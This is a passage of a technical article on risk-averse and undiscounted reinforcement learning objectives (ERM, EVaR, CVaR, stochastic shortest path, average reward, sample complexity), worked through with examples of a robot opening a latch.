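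w(s) ≥ Σ Bₐ(s,s′) w(s′) − bₐ(s) for every state s and action a.

The example has three constraints: w(dry) is at least −1.952, w(dry) is at least 1.568 × w(oiled), and w(oiled) is at least −1.108. The sum of w(dry) and w(oiled) is smallest when w(oiled) = −1.108 and w(dry) = −1.738. In each state, the best action is the one whose constraint holds with equality. Linear programs are convenient because reliable software for solving them is widely available. However, the coefficients are exponentials, which can be too large to handle easily in practice. With β = 1 and a reward of −100, one of them is about 10⁴³.

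### Why no other policy does better

The calculation above compares only stationary policies. Su and colleagues use a squeeze argument, which bounds one sequence between two others that have the same limit, to show that policies using memory or a clock can't do better than the best stationary policy. In outline, such an argument can go as follows.

Let w* be the exponential values of a stationary policy, such as the one policy iteration finds, and suppose L leaves w* unchanged. Let wₜ be the result of t sweeps starting from −1. This is the best score any policy can reach in t steps, including policies that use the full history. The claim is that wₜ approaches w* as t grows.

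From below, wₜ is at least the score of the stationary policy over the same t steps, and that score approaches w*.

To bound wₜ from above, we start the sweeps from cw* instead of −1, where c is a positive number small enough that every entry of cw* lies between −1 and 0. Raising the starting table never lowers the result, so these sweeps stay at or above wₜ. Since no entry of b is negative, each sweep lowers the table or leaves it as it is, and the table can't fall below w*. It therefore converges to a limit that L leaves unchanged. If every policy ends the task, w* is the only table of negative numbers that L leaves unchanged, so the limit is w*.

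Any policy's score over t steps is at most wₜ, and wₜ approaches w*, so no policy can have a higher total than the stationary one.

The last step of the proof above requires every policy to end the task. If waiting at the latch had a reward of zero, the equation would have many solutions, just as it does for the mean return. The rewards can have any sign, because exponentials are always positive and so B and b never have negative entries. Su points out that earlier work on total reward had required all rewards to have the same sign, which excludes a robot that gets a negative reward for each step and a positive one at the end.

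### From ERM to EVaR

EVaR doesn't have the tower property, so a planner can't compute it backwards. But EVaR is defined as the largest value over β of ERM plus (log α)/β, and the designer wants the policy with the largest EVaR. Since the two maximisations can be done in either order, the planner can fix β, find the best policy for ERM, add (log α)/β, and repeat for other values of β. Each policy it finds is stationary, and if it tries the best β, one of them maximises EVaR.

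The score as a function of β can have several peaks, so a standard search for a single maximum may stop at the wrong one. Su and colleagues search a finite grid instead, adapted from the discounted version by Hau and colleagues. For a chosen error δ, each grid value follows from the one before:

βₖ₊₁ = βₖ log α / (βₖδ + log α).

The formula spaces the grid so that the penalty falls by δ from each value of β to the next. The best ERM can't rise as β rises, so a β between two grid values can score at most δ more than the smaller of the two. The grid ends when the penalty is δ or less, because a larger β could then improve the score by at most δ.

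It remains to choose the first value, β₀. With a discount, the return has a known range, and Hau and colleagues compute the smallest grid value they need from it. The latch can stay stuck for any number of tries, so its total has no such range. The algorithm in Su and colleagues' paper lowers β₀ until the best ERM at β₀ is within δ of the best mean. No smaller β can then help by more than δ, since ERM never exceeds the mean. (The inequality printed in their Theorem 4.2 appears to have its sign reversed, but the proof in the appendix has it the right way round.)

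For the latch with oil, take α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1. The best mean is −2, and at β₀ = 0.05 the best ERM is about −2.10, just within δ of that mean. The penalty at β₀ is 46.05, so the grid has 461 values. Oiling reaches an EVaR of about −3.32, at a β near 2.8. For any β below about 1.7, the penalty is so large that even the best mean would score below −3.32, and above about 3.5 every policy has an ERM of minus infinity. That leaves six of the 461 values, and a program that checks only those six returns the same policy.

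The resulting policy is stationary, but unlike the best ERM policy for a given β, it can depend on where the robot starts, because the best β for EVaR depends on the risk of the entire run. Suppose that before reaching the latch, the robot has a long drive whose total reward is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30. At α = 0.1, the best β for the whole job is then about 0.07, and the plan is to try the latch without oil. If the robot replans at the door with the same α, β rises to about 2.8 and it uses the oil. A designer who wants to maximise the EVaR of the whole job therefore has to prevent the robot from replanning on the way.

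### Which risk measures benefit

The table gives the simplest class of policies guaranteed to contain an optimal one. It follows a table by Su and colleagues but corrects the entry on whether VaR is coherent.

| Risk measure | Coherent | Depends only on the distribution of the return | With a discount | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | Yes | Stationary | Stationary |
| ERM | No | Yes | Markov | Stationary |
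| EVaR | Yes | Yes | Markov | Stationary |
| Nested CVaR | Yes | No | Stationary | Stationary, if the value is finite |
| VaR | No | Yes | History-dependent | History-dependent |
| CVaR | Yes | Yes | History-dependent | History-dependent |

For the mean, β is zero, and multiplying it by γ^t leaves it at zero. For ERM, a discount shrinks β over time, which explains the ERM row. The EVaR row follows because the best EVaR policy is the best ERM policy for some β. A discount shrinks that β too, so the robot has to keep track of the time step.

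Nested CVaR uses the same α at every step, so neither the time nor the past enters into it, with or without a discount.

VaR and CVaR need history even without discounting. Suppose the robot's drive to the door has a cost of 0 or 3, with equal probability. At the door, it can call a person, at a cost of 1, or force the latch, at a cost of 0 with probability 0.8 and 4 with probability 0.2. There is no discount, and the robot always arrives at the same time step.

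| What the robot does at the door | CVaR at α = 0.5 | VaR at α = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Always calls | −4 | −4 |
| Always forces the latch | −4 | −4 |
| Forces the latch only after a free drive | −4 | −4 |
| Forces the latch only after a costly drive | −3.8 | −3 |

The best policy depends on what the drive cost, even though the door is in the same state either way. CVaR is the average of the worst half of runs. After a costly drive, the run is already in that half, so the robot may as well force the latch, which has the better mean, an average cost of 0.8. After a free drive, the run is still in the better half, and a failed attempt to force the latch would move it into the worst half. Choosing at random without regard to the drive doesn't help, because every such mixture also has a CVaR of −4.

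Under ERM, the robot makes the same choice in both cases, because the cost of the drive multiplies the exponential for both options by the same factor. The robot forces the latch at β = 0.1 and calls at β = 0.2.

A designer can still optimise CVaR by adding the running total to the state. The best policy then depends only on this larger state. But the running total is generally continuous, so the planner has to divide it into a grid, which complicates both the computation and the policy. Hau and colleagues warn that a common alternative, which adds a changing risk level to the state instead, can overestimate the achievable value and return a suboptimal policy. This alternative was also slow in their tests, taking 780 seconds on one inventory task, compared with about one second for their EVaR algorithm.

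The abstract of Su and colleagues' paper makes the advantage of total reward look larger than it is. It contrasts discounted problems, most of which "require complex history-dependent policies", with total-reward problems under ERM and EVaR, for which stationary policies are enough. This comparison changes both the risk measure and the criterion. A designer who moves from discounted CVaR to total-reward EVaR no longer has to track history, but most of that gain comes from giving up CVaR, since policies for discounted EVaR already need only the current state and the time step. A designer who removes the discount but keeps CVaR still has to track history.

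For ERM and EVaR, dropping the discount thus allows the best policy to be stationary, rather than a Markov policy that can change with the time step. This is useful for tasks of unknown length, but not for short tasks with a fixed number of steps, where the best policy may depend on the time step anyway.

### Stationary policies with a discount

Leaving out the discount is not the only way to get a stationary risk-averse policy. Mortensen and Talebi (2025), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, keep the discount but apply ERM afresh at each step, always with the same β:

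V(s) = max over actions a of [r(s,a) + γ × (ERM at β of V(S′))].

They prove that some stationary deterministic policy is optimal for this recursive objective. The ordinary contraction argument works because two tables of values that differ by at most d also have ERMs that differ by at most d. Grand-Clément shows that the argument works for any risk measure that never gives a better return a lower score and that rises by exactly the amount of any guaranteed bonus, which includes nested CVaR and nested EVaR. The values are also always finite, so the designer doesn't have to check how large β may be.

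The drawback is that V no longer measures the risk of the return. For example, suppose a robot will receive +10 with probability 0.9 or −10 with probability 0.1 at step 69. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is about +5 or −5. With β = 0.1, recursive ERM gives a value of 2.53 if the random outcome occurs on the last move, and 3.41 if it occurs on the first move and the payment still comes at step 69. The payments, and therefore the discounted return, have the same distribution in both cases, so the ERM of the discounted return is 3.41 in both.

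Without a discount, recursive and ordinary ERM are equal because of the tower property. Both are 5.06, regardless of when the random outcome is decided. With total reward, ERM can therefore have both a stationary policy and a value that depends only on the distribution of the return. With a discount, the designer has to give up one of these properties.

For other nested measures, the step-by-step value differs from the risk of the whole run with or without a discount, and the gap can be large. Hau and colleagues compare the measures on the sum of five independent, normally distributed rewards, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Good and bad draws partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum is √5, or 2.24, and its CVaR, the average of its worst tenth, is −3.9. Nested CVaR adds up the averages of the worst tenth of each reward, which gives −8.8. With 100 rewards, nested CVaR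 would be ten times as far below zero as ordinary CVaR.

The policies differed too. On the inventory task, the paper's algorithm reached an EVaR of 67.4, while a policy that ignored risk scored 40.6 and the nested CVaR policy scored zero. Nested ERM scored 24.9, against 50.7 for ordinary ERM at the same β of 0.5. Scoring every policy by EVaR favoured the paper's algorithm, which optimises that measure. Still, a designer who wants low risk over the whole run can't assume that a nested measure will give it.

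A nested measure does have a clear meaning, which Grand-Clément explains by imagining an adversary who changes the probabilities. Under ordinary CVaR at α = 0.5, the adversary can at most double the probability of any complete run. Under nested CVaR, it can double the probability of every move, so a run of ten moves can become up to 1,024 times as likely. That is far too pessimistic for a latch whose probabilities are known. But if a robot's transition probabilities are guesses that could be wrong in every state, the designer may want protection against an error at each step.

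Mortensen and Talebi give another reason to choose a recursive measure. A policy that controls the risk of the whole run may still send the robot through very dangerous states if it does so rarely enough. If the robot can choose between a sure 3 and the two-stage gamble, maximising CVaR at α = 0.5 leads it to choose the gamble, with an even chance of entering the dangerous state, while maximising nested CVaR leads it to take the sure 3. If the dangerous state is a staircase with people on it, the owner may prefer the robot that maximises nested CVaR, even though its policy looks too cautious judged by return alone.

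## When the undiscounted total is finite, and what to use when it is not

The proof that stationary policies are enough for ERM and EVaR works only if every stationary policy ends the task. This condition, called transience, is a strong assumption for robots, although Su and colleagues call it "relatively mild". Almost any robot can stand still, and one that does so forever never reaches the sink. A robot that can roll back and forth between two rooms also violates the condition.

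Su and colleagues also write that transient MDPs generalise the stochastic shortest path problem. Under the condition of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, the stochastic shortest path problem is the more general of the two. Their condition allows policies that never finish as long as their total reward is minus infinity, so the latch task with a waiting action at −0.05 a step counts as a stochastic shortest path problem even though it isn't transient.

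### What the weaker condition gives up

For the mean return, the weaker condition is enough for most purposes. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis prove that under this condition Bellman's equation has exactly one solution, sweeps converge to it from any starting guess, and some stationary policy that ends the task is optimal. Their proof covers tasks with both positive and negative costs. In a fixed maze, the condition means that a path leads from every point to the goal and every loop has a positive total cost.

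Without discounting, the designer loses the guaranteed speed of convergence. At the latch with a waiting action, a sweep replaces V by the larger of −0.2 + 0.9V for trying and −0.05 + V for waiting. Waiting gives the larger value whenever V is above −1.5. From a starting guess of zero, the estimate falls by only 0.05 per sweep for 30 sweeps, then converges geometrically to −2. A starting guess of 100 needs about 2,030 sweeps to reach −1.5. While two estimates are both above −1.5, each sweep leaves the distance between them unchanged, so the operator is not a contraction.

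A designer who needs transience can sometimes get it from the task itself. If every step drains the battery and an empty battery ends the task, no policy can run forever. The charge then has to be part of the state, so a robot with 20 states and 500 levels of charge needs a table of 10,000 entries. Giving every step a 1% chance of ending the task avoids the larger table, but for the mean return this is the same as discounting by 0.99.

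### Free waiting

If waiting costs nothing, even the weaker condition fails. Waiting forever at the latch is then better than trying, and Bellman's equation has many solutions. Bertsekas and Yu (2013) analyse such cases in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, starting from a one-state example in which the robot can stay at a cost of a or finish at a cost of b. If a is positive, finishing is optimal and the equation has one solution. If a is negative, staying forever is optimal and the optimal cost is minus infinity. If a is zero and b is positive, never finishing is optimal, but sweeps from most starting guesses don't find its value.

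A designer who builds a robot to open doors probably doesn't want a policy that never opens one. Bertsekas and Yu show how to find the best policy among those that finish. When the problem is stated in rewards, the planner has to start from a pessimistic guess. If the guess at the latch is −10, successive sweeps raise it to −9.2, then −8.48, and it converges to −2, the value of trying until the latch opens. If the guess is −1, it stays at −1, which isn't the value of any stationary policy here.

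The designer can also add a penalty for every step. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022), one of several works that do this, usually assumes that every step costs at least some fixed positive amount, which gives every policy that never finishes an infinite cost from some state. A penalty of 0.001 per step at the latch changes the total for trying from −2 to −2.01 and the total for waiting from zero to minus infinity. The penalty must be large enough to give every step a positive cost. If the robot gets a reward of 0.01 each time it goes round some loop of two steps, a penalty of 0.001 per step won't stop it, because it still gains 0.008 each time.

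Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis point out that optimal stopping problems fail their condition for the same reason. Suppose a robot watches a bird feeder and must choose when to take its only photograph. It receives no reward until it presses the shutter, so never pressing it gives a total of zero. That policy isn't optimal if a photograph is worth something, but it is enough to give Bellman's equation more than one solution.

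All this assumes finitely many states and actions. With infinitely many actions, the total can be unbounded even if every stationary policy ends the task. Bertsekas and Yu recall the "blackmailer's problem", in which a blackmailer demands an amount u between 0 and 1 at each step, and the victim permanently refuses to pay with probability u². A constant demand of u brings 1/u on average, so 0.1 brings 10 and 0.01 brings 100. Smaller demands always bring more, so there is no best constant demand. Demands of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on bring an infinite expected total, because the victim has an even chance of never refusing and the sum of the demands is infinite.

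Robotics problems also often have infinitely many states, since joint angles are continuous. *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Bertsekas, 2017) extends the idea of a policy that finishes to such problems when costs are never negative. Within a suitable class of functions, the smallest solution of Bellman's equation is the optimal cost over all policies, and the largest is the optimal cost over policies that finish. If the two are equal, the standard methods work well.

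### What the sign of the rewards does

Maximizing a finite total can still produce the wrong behavior. Suppose a walking robot earns +1 for every step it stays upright and +10 for sitting down in its charging dock, which ends the task. At each step it also has a 1% chance of breaking down, which ends the task with no further reward. The task is transient if the robot can only walk or dock. Walking until it breaks down earns an expected total of 1/0.01 = 100, so a robot that maximizes the total never docks.

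With γ = 0.9, walking on is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 9.2, so the robot docks at once for a reward of 10. But above a γ of about 0.909 the robot walks on again, and at γ = 0.99 walking on is worth about 50. Discounting does not fix the underlying fault, which is that the designer set the bonus for staying upright too high. With a bonus below 0.1 per step, the robot would dock under total reward as well.

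Discounting can also hide a fault. If the robot could never break down, the undiscounted total for walking on would be infinite, and the planner's estimate would rise by 1 with every sweep, which a designer would notice. With discounting at γ = 0.99, the planner would return 100, which would not look wrong. Total reward is only a partial safeguard, however, because with the 1% chance of breakdown the undiscounted total is also 100.

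Negative rewards cause the opposite problem. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and a goal 20 steps away is worth +10, so reaching it gives a total of −10. If the robot can end the run at once by driving into a wall, for a reward of zero, crashing is the better policy. Discounting doesn't help, because the 20 penalties all come no later than the bonus, so at any γ they add up to at least twice its discounted value. The designer has to give the crash a penalty of more than 10 or make the goal worth more than 20.

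Both examples depend on the sink state giving zero reward. When all other rewards are negative, they favor ending the run, however it ends, and when all are positive, they favor continuing it. Su and colleagues allow rewards of both signs, so a designer can distinguish good endings from bad ones through the reward for moving into the sink, though the designer still has to choose those rewards.

### Endings in learned rewards

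The same bias appears when a robot learns its rewards from demonstrations. In adversarial imitation learning, a discriminator network estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert and not from the robot, and the robot's reward rises with D. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examines two common formulas for this reward: −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. With both formulas, the state after the end of a run implicitly gets zero reward.

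In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert moves from a first state to a second and then to the goal. A robot that goes back once from the second state to the first gets no reward for that move, because the expert never makes it, but it gets the reward for the first move twice. With the paper's rewards of 0.3 for the first move and 0.477 for the last, and γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.77 and the route with a detour has 1.06. Circling between the two states forever gives an even higher return. A γ below about 0.73 would remove the incentive to circle in this example, but the paper notes that the values of γ that work depend heavily on the task.

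This bias had large effects in experiments. On the simulated one-legged Hopper, Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator at 0.5 for every action, so the robot earned the same positive reward at each step and learned nothing from the expert. It still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and more than a policy trained to copy the expert's actions directly. Hopper runs end when the robot falls, so a constant reward per step trains it to avoid falling. On a simulated arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible, the same positive formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

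They fix this by also learning a reward for the sink state, which the robot collects at every step after the end. The ending can then be good or bad, depending on what the expert did. With this change, the arm learned the task quickly. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that the fix turns a finite-length task into an endless one. It therefore needs a discount. A reward of r per step in the sink is worth γr/(1 − γ), or 99r at γ = 0.99, and the sum is infinite at γ = 1. To use total reward, the designer would instead have to learn a single reward for the moment of ending.

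### When the ERM is minus infinity

Risk aversion makes the conditions stricter. For the mean return, the condition depends on P, the matrix of transition probabilities between states other than the sink. Its spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is the factor by which each multiplication by P scales a vector in the long run. An MDP is transient exactly when this factor is below 1 for every stationary policy. For ERM, the matrix B from the exponential Bellman equation replaces P. Su and colleagues prove that in a transient MDP, a stationary policy has a finite ERM from every state exactly when the spectral radius of B is below 1.

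B multiplies each probability by exp(−βr), so whether the ERM is finite depends on the product of B's entries around a loop. Suppose that after each failed try at the latch, the robot has to step back and realign itself, at a reward of −0.1. A full loop then has probability 0.9 and a reward of −0.3, and the product is 0.9 × exp(0.3β). The product reaches 1 at a β of about 0.35, and the ERM is minus infinity at that β and above. If the robot earned 0.3 for realigning instead, the loop would have a positive total reward, and the product would stay below 1 at every β. A large entry outside a loop, such as the 1.57 for oiling the latch, does not make the ERM infinite, because the robot oils the latch only once.

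Proposition D.1 in Su and colleagues gives the simplest case, a single state with a reward of −1 per step and a probability ε of continuing. The ERM is minus infinity once β reaches −log ε (about 0.105 for ε = 0.9), for the same reason as at the latch. A designer who picks β by hand can therefore set a level of caution at which every policy scores minus infinity, so the objective can't be used to choose among them.

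A planning algorithm may not detect that the entropic risk measure (ERM) of the total reward is infinite. Policy iteration must start from a policy with a finite ERM, and Su and colleagues say they have no practical way to find one. The linear program is safer because, if no policy has a finite ERM from every state, its minimum is unbounded and a standard solver reports this.

A waiting action causes a different failure. Su and colleagues start value iteration at w = 0, which corresponds to an infinite future reward, and rely on the sweeps to lower it. At the latch with β = 0.25, waiting has a reward of −0.05 and multiplies the next value by 1.013, so a value of zero stays at zero. Trying gives a lower value, −0.105. The sweeps therefore stay at zero and the resulting policy is to wait, although waiting forever has an ERM of minus infinity. Starting from w = −1, the sweeps reach the correct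 value of −1.952, although waiting has the higher value for the first 37 or so. The linear program also gives the correct value. So the paper's value iteration can fail without transience, but a designer could work around this problem for this task.

### Why EVaR stays finite

EVaR doesn't have this problem in a transient MDP. It takes the best value over all β, so a single β with a finite ERM is enough to keep it above minus infinity. Such a β always exists, because B approaches P as β falls to zero. The spectral radius of P is below 1, so the spectral radius of B is also below 1 for a small enough β. This follows from a lemma in the appendix of Su and colleagues' paper that the ERM of the total approaches its mean as β goes to zero, though they don't state the conclusion outright.

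For the example with a reward of −1 and a 0.9 chance of continuing, the mean is −10. EVaR is about −47 at α = 0.1 and about −98 at α = 0.001. EVaR falls without limit as α approaches zero, but it is finite at every α above zero. CVaR and VaR are at least as high as EVaR, so they can't be minus infinity either. This is a practical reason to set the level of caution through α, since every α above zero gives a meaningful objective in a transient task.

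### Nested CVaR and the chance of continuing

Nested CVaR offers no such guarantee. In the same one-state example, let v be its value. At each step the robot gets −1 and then faces either the end, worth zero, or another step, worth v. Continuing is the worse outcome. If its probability, ε, is below α, it makes up a share ε/α of the worst α fraction, and

v = −1 + (ε/α)v, so v = −α/(α − ε).

With ε = 0.9 and α = 0.95, this gives −19, compared with a mean of −10 and an ordinary CVaR of about −10.5. An α of 0.95 adds little caution, since it excludes only the best 5% of outcomes at each step.

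If ε is at least α, the task continues in all of the worst α fraction of outcomes. The equation becomes v = −1 + v, which has no finite solution, and the value after t sweeps is −t. This is Proposition C.1 in Su and colleagues, though their printed proof has a minus sign before the next value where there should be a plus. The proposition also covers nested EVaR, which at α = 0.95 is still finite but already about −50.

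The condition is hard to meet at the levels of caution people use. In this example, the value at α = 0.1 is finite only if the task ends with probability above 0.9 at every step, which limits the average run to about 1.1 steps. At α = 0.5 the limit is 2 steps. Adding a discount makes the value finite again but not meaningful, because with γ = 0.99 and any α up to 0.9, nested CVaR is −100, the value of a task that never ends.

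Ahmadi, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Averse Stochastic Shortest Path Planning*, proposed nested coherent risk measures for this kind of problem and said that a special Bellman equation yields optimal stationary policies. Su and colleagues say that their own proposition contradicts the first theorem of that paper. The arithmetic of their counterexample is correct and easy to check by hand. Any guarantee for nested CVaR under total reward therefore needs a condition that rules the counterexample out. One sufficient condition is that the chance of continuing is below α in every state and under every action.

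### Tasks that never end

An office robot that delivers mail every day has no final state, so its total reward is usually infinite under any useful policy. The standard alternative is the average reward per step, which Dewanto and Gallagher trace to Ronald Howard's work in 1960. With finitely many states and bounded rewards, this average is finite for every stationary policy.

Suppose the robot makes delivery trips without end. A short trip takes 10 steps and delivers one package, and a longer one takes 15 steps and delivers two at the end. The longer trips deliver 0.133 packages per step and the short ones 0.1, so a planner that maximizes average reward picks the longer trips without needing a value for γ. A discounted planner with γ = 0.9 picks the short trips, because their discounted return is 0.535, compared with 0.519 for the longer ones. It picks the longer trips only when γ is above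 about 0.908.

Schwartz and Mahadevan made this case for cyclical tasks. Singh (1994), in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Average-Payoff Markovian Decision Processes*, repeated it for problems whose best behaviour is a repeating cycle, and derived average-reward versions of the standard learning algorithms. A discount may not even change the objective in such tasks. If a policy's score is its discounted return, averaged over the states the robot visits in the long run, then the expected reward at every step is the long-run average g. The score is g + γg + γ²g + …, or g/(1 − γ), so every γ ranks policies by their average reward. This doesn't hold when the score is the return from one particular starting state, because early rewards then carry extra weight.

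Schwartz's algorithm, R-learning, keeps a running estimate ρ of the average reward and subtracts it from each reward before updating its values, which stops the values from growing without limit. It updates ρ only after the robot takes the action it currently rates best, so that exploratory actions don't distort the estimate. The designer has to set two learning rates, one for the values and one for ρ, which is a known weakness of the method.

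*A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues, 2026) reports renewed interest in average reward and extends R-learning to actions of varying duration. It estimates the reward per unit of time with a modified harmonic mean of the rates from single actions. This mean does not generally equal the long-run rate. For example, a robot that alternates between two one-second actions with rewards of 1 and 9 earns 5 per second, but the harmonic mean of the two rates is 1.8. The tests used a two-state problem and Bitcoin trading, so they offer little evidence about robots.

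### Risk in tasks that never end

Average reward is risk-neutral, like the expected total, and several recent works try to make it account for risk. In *Planning and Learning in Average Risk-Aware MDPs*, Wang and Delage (2025) replace the expectation with a dynamic risk measure, which is applied anew at each step, as nested measures are. They give a planning algorithm and two learning algorithms, and prove that the planning algorithm and one of the learning ones converge to the optimum.

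Rojas and Lee's *Burning RED* (2024) learns several quantities at once from a single stream of experience. When applied to the CVaR of the reward per step, it estimates the VaR, the CVaR and the values of actions together, whereas methods for the CVaR of a return typically enlarge the state or solve several MDPs. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies a closely related objective, the CVaR of the cost of one step after the system has settled down. In experiments on machine replacement and energy storage, its method came closer to the best CVaR on average than Rojas and Lee's and changed its preferred policy less often. Its convergence guarantee is local and applies only if the learned policy comes close enough to a suitable policy late enough in training.

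The CVaR of a single step differs from the CVaR of a return. As Wang and colleagues note, the single-step CVaR doesn't distinguish isolated bad steps from clusters of them. A robot that fails on ten scattered days a year gets the same score as one that fails ten days in a row, if the daily costs have the same distribution. A warehouse owner may care a great deal about the difference, because a spare robot can cover for one day but perhaps not for ten.

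### What average reward ignores when the task ends

A formula in Dewanto and Gallagher shows what is lost when a designer uses average reward for a task that ends. As γ approaches 1, the discounted value of a policy is

g/(1 − γ) + h + an error that goes to zero.

The first quantity, g, is the average reward per step. The second, h, called the bias, measures what the policy gains or loses before it settles into its long-run behaviour. For a policy that ends the task, g is zero and h is the expected total reward. At the latch, h is −2. The discounted value there is −1.83 at γ = 0.99, an error of 0.17. At γ = 0.999 the error is about 0.02.

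Average reward depends only on g, so it can't rank trying the latch, pushing the door and calling a person against each other, but it ranks all three above waiting forever at −0.05 a step. The same is true of the long-run CVaR of a single step. Arthur Veinott's finer criterion, from 1969, maximises g first and uses h to break ties. In a task where every policy ends, this is the same as maximising total reward.

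Average reward can reverse the ranking given by total reward, even if a new run starts as soon as the last one ends. The average is then the mean total of a run divided by its mean length. Trying the latch has a total of −2 over 10 steps, or −0.2 per step. Pushing the door has a total of −1.67 over 3.3 steps, or −0.5 per step. Pushing is better by total reward, but trying is better by average reward because its negative reward is spread over more steps. Waiting forever is better than both by average reward, at −0.05 per step.

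The ranking changes again if every open door is worth 5. Trying then earns 0.3 per step and pushing earns 1, so the robot pushes. Reward per step is a sensible objective for a robot with a corridor of doors to open, since time spent on one door delays the next, but for a robot with a single door it accounts for later doors that don't exist.

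## Whether undiscounted objectives can be learned from samples

In most of the examples so far, the designer knows how likely each action is to succeed. A robot usually has to estimate those probabilities from its own attempts. Without a discount, a tiny error in one estimate can completely change the value of a state.

Suppose the robot falls into a trap. Each attempt to get out carries no penalty and succeeds with probability p, and reaching the goal just outside gives a reward of 1. If p is above zero, the robot eventually gets out, so its expected total reward is 1 whether p is one half or one in a million, but if p is zero, the total is 0. With a discount factor γ, the expected value is p/(1 − (1 − p)γ), which rises smoothly from zero as p rises. At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.001, it is about 0.09.

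The robot cannot establish that p is zero from any finite number of failures. Ruling out a p of 0.001 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 failures in a row, and even then p could be 0.0001, which would still make the total 1. The discounted value is easier to estimate because at γ = 0.99 it is never more than 100p. After about 30,000 failures in a row, the robot can be 95% confident that the value is below 0.01 and give up. Besides reducing noise, as regularisation does, a discount therefore removes the influence of events too rare for the robot to test.

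The latch is easier to learn about than the trap, because each try has a reward of −0.2. If the latch opens with probability p on each try, the expected total reward for trying until it opens is −0.2/p, which gets worse as p falls. When calling a person has a reward of −3, trying is better only if p is above 0.067, and 44 failures in a row rule that out with 95% confidence. The robot doesn't need to distinguish a p of 0.001 from a p of zero, because it should call a person in either case.

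### A free action that has never done anything

*Reaching Goals is Hard* (Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2022) proves that this difficulty exists, even when the learner has more help than a real robot gets. The learner can use a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses. With high probability, it must return a policy whose expected cost is within ε of the cost of the best policy that reaches the goal.

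In an example from Chen and colleagues, a robot can finish at once at a cost of 0.5, or wait at no cost. Suppose the learner takes n samples of waiting and none shows any change. Waiting might still have a 1/n chance per step of reaching the goal, in which case the robot should wait and finish at no cost. Or it might have the same chance of leading to a state where finishing costs 1, in which case the robot should finish at once. Either choice is wrong by 0.5 in one of these cases. In both cases, the chance that n samples show no change is about 37%, so the learner often can't tell them apart. Chen and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can guarantee an error below 0.5 with a failure rate below 1/16, however many samples it takes.

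*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves a similar result for goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always" and "eventually". In its example, the robot must eventually reach a state h. One action leads to h with probability p per step, another leads to a dead end with the same probability, and the robot doesn't know which is which. The chance of seeing a move to h or the dead end in N tries is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, that chance is at most 0.1% in 1,000 tries, and a robot that sees neither has to guess which action leads to h.

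By their theorem, a finite-sample guarantee is possible exactly when some fixed number of steps is enough to decide whether a run has met the goal. "Reach h within 50 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach h" does not. The result matters for total reward because, when the only reward is a single reward of 1 for reaching h, the expected total reward is the probability of eventually reaching h.

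Every policy in that example ends at h or at the dead end, so the MDP is transient. Transience makes the total reward finite, but it doesn't limit how long the task can take to end, and the learner needs such a limit. Checking that every policy ends the task is therefore not enough to show that a robot can learn it.

### What the designer has to know

Chen and colleagues also show which extra knowledge makes learning possible. Let S and A be the numbers of states and actions, and let B be the expected cost of the best policy from the worst starting state. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of samples that a learner needs in the hardest tasks is

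S A B² T / ε².

Here T is the smaller of two numbers: B divided by the smallest cost of any step, and any upper bound the designer knows on the best policy's expected time to the goal. If a step can have zero cost and the designer doesn't know a time bound, T is infinite, which is the impossible case above. Their algorithm needs about as many samples as this formula gives, so the bound can't be improved much.

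T appears in the formula because rare successes are hard to measure. For a latch that opens with probability 0.1, estimating the expected total of −2 to within about 1% takes around 90,000 tries. A latch with a reward of −0.002 per try and a 0.001 chance of opening also has an expected total of −2, but the same accuracy takes about 10 million tries. The smallest penalty per step matters even if the best policy is fast, because the learner has to check that no slow action with a small penalty is better.

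For a robot with 20 states, 5 actions, B = 2 and ε = 0.02, the formula gives 40 million samples if the smallest step cost is 0.05 and 2 billion if it is 0.001. If steps can have zero cost but a time bound of 100 steps is known, it gives 100 million. If every step costs 1, T equals B, and the number of samples grows with the cube of B, much as it grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ) in discounted problems. So total reward isn't always harder to learn, but the horizon has to come from the task because there is no γ to set it.

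| What the designer knows | What it makes possible | Where a robot designer could get it |
|---|---|---|
| A positive minimum cost per step | Learning from finitely many samples with a simulator | Energy use, wear, or a time penalty in the reward |
| An upper bound on the best policy's expected time to the goal | The same, even if some steps are free | The battery's capacity, or records of similar jobs |
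| A way to finish from any state at a fixed cost | Efficient learning from the robot's own runs, if steps also have a positive minimum cost | A person who can come and complete the task |

Most robot designers have at least one of these. A positive cost is the easiest to get because the designer writes the reward function, but adding an artificial penalty also changes the objective. A penalty of 0.001 per step lowers the total by 1 for a policy that takes 1,000 steps, which cancels the reward for delivering a package. These results also assume that no step has a positive reward, so they don't cover a robot that collects bonuses on the way.

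A designer who doesn't know a time bound can still set one as part of the goal. The learner then only has to do about as well as the best policy that finishes within, say, 100 steps on average. Chen and colleagues prove that this goal is always learnable. The best policy under such a limit may have to choose between actions at random. Suppose one action finishes at once at a cost of 1, and another is free but finishes with probability 1/3. If the average run may last two steps, the best policy takes the free action with probability 3/4 at each step, for an expected total cost of 0.5.

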